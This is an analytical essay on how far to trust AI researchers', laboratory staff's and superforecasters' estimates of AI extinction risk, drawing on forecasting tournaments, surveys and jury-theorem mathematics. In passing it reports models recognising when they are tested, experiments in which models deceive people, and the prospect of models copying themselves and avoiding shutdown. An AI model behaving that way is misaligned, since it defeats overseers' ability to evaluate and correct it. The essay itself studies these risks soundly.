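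The study is better evidence of how unusual such an audience can be. The audience's average estimate before the talk was about three times the AI researchers', but the wording may explain part of that gap, because the audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Another comparison used the same wording for both groups. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, and few of the audience were students, but a pollster who counted these people as informed observers of AI would get a very different result from one who surveyed the university.

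### What laboratory staff can see

Unlike outsiders, company staff use models before release, see unpublished experiments, and hear how far their colleagues trust the safeguards. Jacob Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*.

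Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, considered the risk from present models low. His estimate of over 10% within a decade reflected his worry about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning it with human intentions. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, as saying that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

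These statements contain less inside information than they might seem to. Coxon was describing something he had seen when he said in Mills (2026), *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that models that know they are being tested are now "just a daily fact" of the work. Such awareness makes good test results less reassuring. But he also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure might lead it to do later.

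Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower, saying he gave away no secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private. His post is therefore better evidence of what staff believe than of whether they are right. Even on what they believe it is vague, because neither Coxon nor Marks said how likely their colleagues think extinction is. Hubinger did give a number, but Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) points out that it was his personal estimate and not a company forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such estimates lack both past cases and a tested theory also applies to his, whatever his position.

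If Marks is right about seniority, the reason could be that senior staff know about results that would frighten their juniors too. Or the people who joined Anthropic early and have since risen may have been unusually worried to begin with. Coxon's comparison of his two employers supports the second explanation. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. Both companies build some of the most advanced systems, so their staff probably see much the same technology. If they still draw such different conclusions, much of the difference must come from who joins each company and what people there talk about.

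Coxon only partly fits the pattern of the worried recruit. He knew the argument before he entered the industry, because he had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent time in London among rationalists, a community that has long discussed the dangers of AI. But he joined OpenAI because AI excited him, chose pretraining over safety work, and stayed in it when a friend warned him that it could be dangerous for the world. He became more alarmed as models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected. His case is some evidence that working inside a laboratory can raise concern, though we hear more about people who leave in alarm than about those whose fears fade while they stay.

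### What they stand to gain

Employees have financial reasons to play down the danger. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a frightened public might support restrictions that would lower its share price. An employee who speaks out may also lose friends or a future job in the industry.

AI companies can also profit from talk of danger. Critics suspect that they stress the risks to stand out from competitors or to get regulations that suit them. Calling a model dangerous can also make it sound powerful and worth paying for, and seeming to take the danger seriously can attract recruits who want to prevent it. Business Today's *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'* reports on a leaked memo, apparently by OpenAI's chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, that described Anthropic's narrative as "built on fear", though an executive who sells a competing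 product has her own reasons to think so.

Coxon forfeited his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether keeping them could undermine his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but added, "I like money, bro" (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

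Coxon's OpenAI shares are poor evidence that he was exaggerating. He said that preventing a race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably make OpenAI worth less. His critics can reply that strict regulation would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors and so make the shares worth more. We don't know which effect would be larger, so we can't say whether he was speaking for or against his own interest. Donating the shares removes the doubt about his motives, but it doesn't show that he was right, because people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

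Some of Coxon's critics saw his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulations that favour the biggest companies. He says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at non-profit organisations quickly spread his message, and some of those organisations' funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This shows that he had organised allies, as most people with a public cause do, but not that they planned his departure.

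Other critics addressed the claim itself. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and calling Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Huang and LeCun have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold and LeCun runs an AI company.

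When Amodei predicted that AI would destroy many jobs, LeCun sensibly told people to listen to economists who had spent their careers studying the subject, not to Amodei, Hinton or himself. This advice is hard to follow on extinction, because the people who have spent their careers on that question are mostly the safety researchers whose fears he dismisses. If the way they were selected into the field disqualifies them, there is no equivalent of the economists to consult.

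Safety researchers outside the companies also have interests at stake, since their grants and reputations depend on other people taking the risk seriously. The summit survey offers slight evidence that these interests don't fully explain their views. Asked where the field should direct more or less effort, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on misaligned AI taking over. But they wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, so they may simply have preferred to move resources within their own field.

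Companies can try to hire people with better motives. According to Mills (2026), *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, Amodei worries that some employees join Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money. If they reject people who mainly want to get rich, more of those they hire will share the company's beliefs about the danger. The staff would then have less reason to mislead the public about the risk, but their average estimate would be even less representative of what AI researchers think.

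### A community with its own standards

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people in AI safety come to accept claims as knowledge. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one community. Its members recruit and advise newcomers through web forums and career services, and produce knowledge through forecasting, research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues think that these activities reinforce one another, and that anyone evaluating the community's claims has to understand how it combines these activities with moral convictions.

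Every science has its own training and its own standards for a good argument, so this description isn't an objection by itself. It becomes one if the same people choose the questions, fund the work and judge the results, because a shared error could then last a long time. The group of people involved can be small. Coxon went to the same London parties as Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's work on testing models for national security threats. Three of the six members of Coxon's school-age mathematics team, including Coxon, went on to work for AI laboratories. Another of the three, Joe Benton, left Anthropic shortly before Coxon with a similar warning.

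People in AI safety have often raised such worries themselves. In the online discussion of the summit survey, one participant complained of an echo chamber. He wrote that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. One organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards those ideas, but replied that many of them had probably answered before reading the memos and that their answers varied widely. After Bensinger's survey, people who had publicly predicted lower results also wrote that they had been wrong and tried to work out why.

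This openness makes it less likely that the community is just repeating its own slogans, but a community can criticize itself without questioning the assumptions its members share. Another participant in the summit discussion listed five groups with other outlooks, but all five at least claim to care about existential risk. A third participant pointed out that people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such an event.

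Safety researchers can also answer that where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, and that a community may form because its members noticed a real danger early. Outsiders can test some of the researchers' claims by experiment, but not an estimate such as a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If safety researchers report that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, someone who thinks the whole field is misguided can repeat the experiment, provided the company gives her access to the model.

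## Forecasters as the expert pool

AI safety researchers and laboratory staff know a great deal about AI, but hardly anyone has measured how well they predict. Superforecasters have made unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics, though most have never worked on AI.

A forecasting record is an attractive qualification because a layperson can check it without understanding AI. People also become superforecasters by answering ordinary questions about elections or prices, so they are unlikely to have started because they feared extinction, whereas many safety researchers entered their field for that reason. And parts of the extinction argument concern politics, such as whether governments would shut down a dangerous system in time, which is closer to the questions superforecasters practise on than to an AI researcher's daily work.

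Forecasters' track record comes from much easier questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a six-year comparison of superforecasters with other people in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long. There are also no past cases of AI extinction to consult, and forecasters would need to answer hundreds of questions about rare events to show that they judge small risks well.

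### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, brought superforecasters and specialists together to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, so she has probably swapped the two numbers. The specialists included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers at think tanks. About 30 of the specialists counted as AI experts.

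The organisers advertised the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and asked applicants about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists were therefore partly self-selected, much like the safety researchers.

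Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with members of their own group, moved into mixed teams, and finally considered the arguments of another mixed team. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. The table shows the median forecasts for AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
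| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 was only about 8 times as high. That 2100 estimate, 3%, is lower than the 5% that published AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers answered a broader question.

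Opinions varied widely within each group. The institute later recruited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and two of them were specialists. One of the eleven put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a billion at the start of the follow-up, while another tournament participant recalls giving extinction a 22% chance. The medians, 0.4% for forecasters and 3% for experts, are therefore a poor guide to what any particular forecaster or expert thought.

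The organisers had hoped the two groups would come to agree. Astral Codex Ten describes the plan as combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

The superforecasters' doubts were partly practical. Hadshar reports that teams with low estimates thought an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. These teams also noted that earlier predictions of advanced AI had often failed. Teams with higher estimates replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and might improve itself until it could use methods that were once out of reach.

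Some participants blamed the lack of agreement on the discussion itself. One complained that teams became less active over the months. Another, who was worried about AI, admitted he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped".

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer these predictions were to the answers those groups gave, the higher the participant scored. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) argued for adding measures like this because ordinary forecasting tournaments depend on outcomes that arrive too slowly to be useful here.

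The method assumes that people who are good at predicting others' judgments are also good at forecasting events. Some evidence supports this assumption for short-range questions, but little supports it for long-range ones.

If it does hold, it favours low estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on reciprocal scoring gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The five AI experts with the highest scores gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

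However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends would say. Five people are also too few to tell us much about AI experts.

Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5%, but almost all the participants say 0.5%. A participant who notices the mistake will still predict that the others will say 0.5%, so she will get the same score as someone who makes it. Giving 5% as her own answer won't change her score.

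### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three of the four AI questions were about language models' scores on competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

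| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and counting them as a single result, with the geometric mean of the four ratios, gives only about 3 to 1. The results are also evidence only about how fast AI improves, and somebody could be right about that but wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

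The Forecasting Research Institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that, over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering within their own fields. The specialists were less accurate on green technology, for instance. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was almost twice the superforecasters' forecast, and both were far too high.

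In both AI and green technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology. So some of the AI experts' success may have come from specialists' tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI in those years.

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules: predicting no change and assuming that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which suited these rules. The median of many people's forecasts was clearly more accurate than one person's forecast, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

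The organisers had hoped to use these results to find out whose long-term forecasts to trust. But participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the results so far don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better figure.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

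### Two months of argument

When the tournament's results came out, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. The institute had already run a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave a smaller group much more time on this one subject. Rosenberg and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

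The study included eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and the two specialists who had given low estimates in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

The organisers chose both groups for their opinions, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general. Several members of the concerned group also had strong forecasting records, so the study didn't cleanly compare forecasters with specialists either.

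The sceptics began with a set of readings on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts. Everyone argued on an online forum and had regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

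| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics had little to do with it. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

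Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. By the end of the study, each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side would have put them. That makes it hard to maintain that superforecasters would change their minds once someone explained the argument for extinction risk to them. Still, a person can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer.

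### What would narrow the gap

The participants also looked for events by the end of 2030 that would change their minds. The two sides' views would converge most if METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group concluded by then that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%.

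In one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap between them would widen. If testers found nothing by 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this outcome more likely, so on average the gap would shrink, but only by about one percentage point.

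The sceptics could not have expected to change their minds much. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. However open-minded she is, if she now puts the risk at 0.1%, she can give herself at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Some events would raise the sceptics' estimates, but only slightly in absolute terms. If AI caused two disasters before 2030 and the second killed more people than the first, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.3%. The concerned group's answers were less consistent. Their median estimate after two such disasters was 37% when they answered quickly, but 17% in a longer exercise on a similar question, which was lower than their initial estimate. They may have realised that such disasters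 could also frighten governments into acting, or the two versions of the question may have differed too much to compare.

Many popular topics did not affect the median estimates. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate at all if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

Among events before 2030, each group would learn most from a change of opinion among people like themselves. If three of five named researchers on AI alignment halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't move. The sceptics would respond most if the median superforecaster from the tournament raised their estimate of the risk to 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new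 evidence, but they can't rule out group loyalty. After two months of talking to each other, the participants still disagreed about who the experts were.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on the distant future. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

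Both the period and the outcomes had changed, so this result alone doesn't show which mattered more. The participants' other answers suggest that time mattered a lot. The concerned group put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%, so counting disasters that many people survive was not enough to produce agreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

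A survey after the 2022 tournament had similar results. Assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1%, and AI experts gave it 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

The near-agreement between 40% and 30% is weak evidence about the actual risk, since nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. It does help explain the dispute, because many sceptics accepted that AI could become harmful but expected people to have centuries to deal with it. If they are right, waiting for clear evidence of danger is much less risky than if the concerned group is right.

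### Newer forecasts

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. Its experts come from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research, so the panel is broader than a list of people who publish AI research. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put this at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progressed so fast that it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work.

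The catastrophe in this question would leave most people alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. Applying the same ratio to the panel's answers would give a 0.5% chance of extinction by 2100 if progress was slow and a 2.5% chance if it was rapid. These estimates are rough because the medians come from different people.

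The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe at 12% without assuming rapid progress. Four years later, after AI had advanced quickly, the panel's experts gave a slightly lower figure even when they assumed rapid progress. The most likely reason is that the two groups were different sorts of people, although the questions also differed.

Superforecasters on the panel were no more optimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing at least $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

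It is too early to score the panel's forecasts of catastrophe. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI's abilities, which was also the main error in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts about governments can be hard to judge even after a relevant event. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.

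In the AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project that involves Tetlock, AI systems make the forecasts. Tim Harford, a columnist at the Financial Times, reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. They also forecast much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, and people can check those forecasts sooner.

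AI forecasters could answer thousands of questions about unlikely events, more than any human would have the patience for. That could make it practical to test whether they overestimate small risks. But they learned from human writing, which includes many published estimates of AI risk, so their agreement with human forecasters would add little independent evidence. Success at predicting small accidents might also be weak evidence that they can predict events that kill a billion people.

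Harford doubts that trading such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He retells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have helped the company make the right decision.

### Whether to side with the superforecasters

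A reader choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% can't dismiss the lower figure as ignorance of the case for AI risk, because the superforecasters who joined the follow-up spent weeks on that case without finding it convincing. The superforecasters also matched the specialists' overall accuracy, and fewer of them came from a movement that worries about extinction.

However, the superforecasters' 0.38% partly depended on their expectation of slow progress, and AI has since moved faster than they predicted. Those who answered the survey after the tournament had given AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. For someone who now thinks its arrival by then is nearly certain, the relevant superforecaster estimate is therefore about 1%, not 0.38%. Timing can't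 explain the whole gap between superforecasters and AI experts, because the experts gave 6% on the same assumption.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to treat as normal. The sceptics in the follow-up started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

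A good forecasting record is a weak reason to trust sceptics about an unprecedented event, because people who expect little to change are usually right. In the tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. Anyone who followed that rule would build up a good record and still miss the change that mattered most. But people who expect dramatic change are often wrong, as the green technology specialists were.

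The superforecasters' record is a better reason to trust them on some parts of the argument than on others. Their experience with politics is relevant to whether governments would respond to warnings, although they have never had to predict a response to a system more capable than people. They have done worse than the specialists at predicting how quickly AI will improve, so a reader has little reason to prefer their view on that question.

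Choosing the lower number also makes less difference to policy than it might seem. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among existential risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when, after the tournament, they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending on these risks. In the follow-up, one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

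## What agreement and disagreement among experts show

A reader who can't decide which group to trust might count opinions across all of them and go with the majority. This works when people's mistakes cancel out. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which the psychologist Kate Gordon had 200 people rank ten objects by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true ranking, while the average of all 200 had a correlation of 0.94.

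### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when to trust a majority. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern version of his theorem. Suppose an odd number of judges, so that there are no ties, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose also that each judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is. Then the majority's probability of being right rises with the number of judges and approaches 100%.

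If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. Writing C(101, k) for the number of ways to choose k judges from 101, the probability of this is:

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 51 to k = 101, ≈ 98%

If 101 judges vote independently and each is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, so it would be better to ask one judge than all 101.

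A yes-or-no vote on whether AI will kill everyone would be almost useless, because people who put the risk at 0.1% and at 25% would both vote no. Experts could vote instead on whether the evidence supports a risk of at least 1%, but nobody knows whether they get such questions right more than half the time.

The theorem also assumes that the judges are equally good. If one person is right 80% of the time and two others 55% of the time, all independently, the majority of the three is right only about 70% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. Anyone adding economists or virologists to a panel of AI researchers therefore has to consider how much they know about the question, as well as how differently they think.

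### How many independent opinions there are

Condorcet's assumption of independence can fail even for people who have never met. If a witness lies convincingly, twelve jurors who never talk to each other may all vote to convict an innocent man. Shared evidence, concepts or methods can lead people to make the same mistake.

Let *v* be the variance of one person's error and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors. The average error of *n* people then has a variance of:

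v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If their errors were independent, it would be v/n. The group's average is therefore only as precise as the average of this many independent opinions:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. If the errors of any two respondents had a correlation of 0.1, the whole group would be worth about ten independent opinions (2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.1)). Ten times as many respondents would still be worth about ten, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for estimates from sources whose errors are related.

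The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. At 0.01 the respondents would count as 97 independent opinions, and at 0.5 they would count as two. Nobody can measure the correlation for extinction forecasts, because that would require known outcomes. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, as one would expect if they shared some errors.

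A survey's usual margin of error doesn't account for correlation between respondents' errors. Suppose a typical researcher's estimate of the risk is off by 15 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the average of 2,778 answers would typically be off by about 0.3 points, but if they had a correlation of 0.1, it would be off by nearly 5. The survey could therefore measure what AI researchers think very precisely and still be a poor guide to the risk.

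AI researchers could make the same errors for many reasons. Most of them learned the subject from similar courses and judge its future by the same few families of language models. Many safety researchers have read the same books and web forums, and colleagues at one company see the same internal results and have similar reasons to believe in its plans. The wording of a survey also affects everyone who takes it, so if an empty box followed by a percent sign leads people to write 5%, it may affect hundreds of answers.

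People also see each other's estimates. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people's predictions became more alike when they could see each other's, which could make the group less accurate. P(doom) figures circulate so widely that many experts must have seen several before giving their own.

Asking different kinds of people would therefore help more than asking more of the same kind. Suppose the opinions of 500 political scientists also had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, but none with those of AI researchers. Surveying these political scientists would add the equivalent of another ten independent opinions, as many as all 2,778 AI researchers supplied.

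The effective number shows how precise a group's average is, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. For example, two groups of 2,778 people could each have members who are right 60% of the time on average and whose answers have a correlation of 0.1.

- In one group, the shared evidence is helpful on 71% of questions, and each person is right 70% of the time on those. On the other questions it is misleading, and each person is right only 36% of the time. The majority is right about 71% of the time.
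- In the other group, the evidence is never misleading. Each person is right 90% of the time on 21% of questions and 52% of the time on the rest. The majority is right about 99% of the time.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) use a similar theorem to conclude that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones, provided that the evidence is helpful more often than misleading.

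If a model recognised that it was being tested, its good results would mislead every expert who relied on them. Experts could also share an error that made them too worried, for instance if they had all grown up with stories about rebellious machines.

Even unanimous agreement can be weak evidence if experts' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. In simulations, this happened about once in 2,000 questions when the underlying correlation was 0.2, and about once in 66 when it was 0.5.

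### When a consensus reflects knowledge

People may agree because they know something, because they share a bias, or because they want to present a united front. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a consensus report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety, and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

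In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that outsiders can treat a consensus as knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He thinks it is likely to be the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree: the people who agree share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse.

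Experts have no consensus on how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction, but AI safety researchers are close to a consensus on a weaker claim, that the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 is at least 5%. All 59 attendees whose answers the organisers of the 2026 summit published gave estimates in that range.

Shared standards require people to mean the same thing by their words. Miller's example of a failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo where, according to one study he cites, delegates could act as if they agreed about "reproductive rights" and "family planning" because each could interpret the terms differently. The summit's attendees had a milder version of this problem with "disempowerment". Standards of evidence differ even more between safety researchers and sceptical forecasters, who disagree about how far to trust a long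 theoretical argument. Miller considers it enough that physicists all use the same equations, even though they disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but safety researchers and forecasters have no such equations.

A survey median wouldn't meet this condition even if the answers were close together. Miller discusses the sociologist Steve Fuller's view that agreement among surveyed people is accidental, because they may understand the question differently and a pollster can change the result by rephrasing it. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had this weakness, since its median was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

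The kinds of evidence that safety researchers can cite mostly support different steps of the argument for extinction. They include experiments in which models deceive people, theoretical arguments about power-seeking, and species that died out after humans arrived. If the deception experiments turned out to be flawed, past extinctions couldn't replace them as evidence that models deceive people. Evidence for global warming converges much better, because thermometers, melting glaciers and rising seas all support the same claim.

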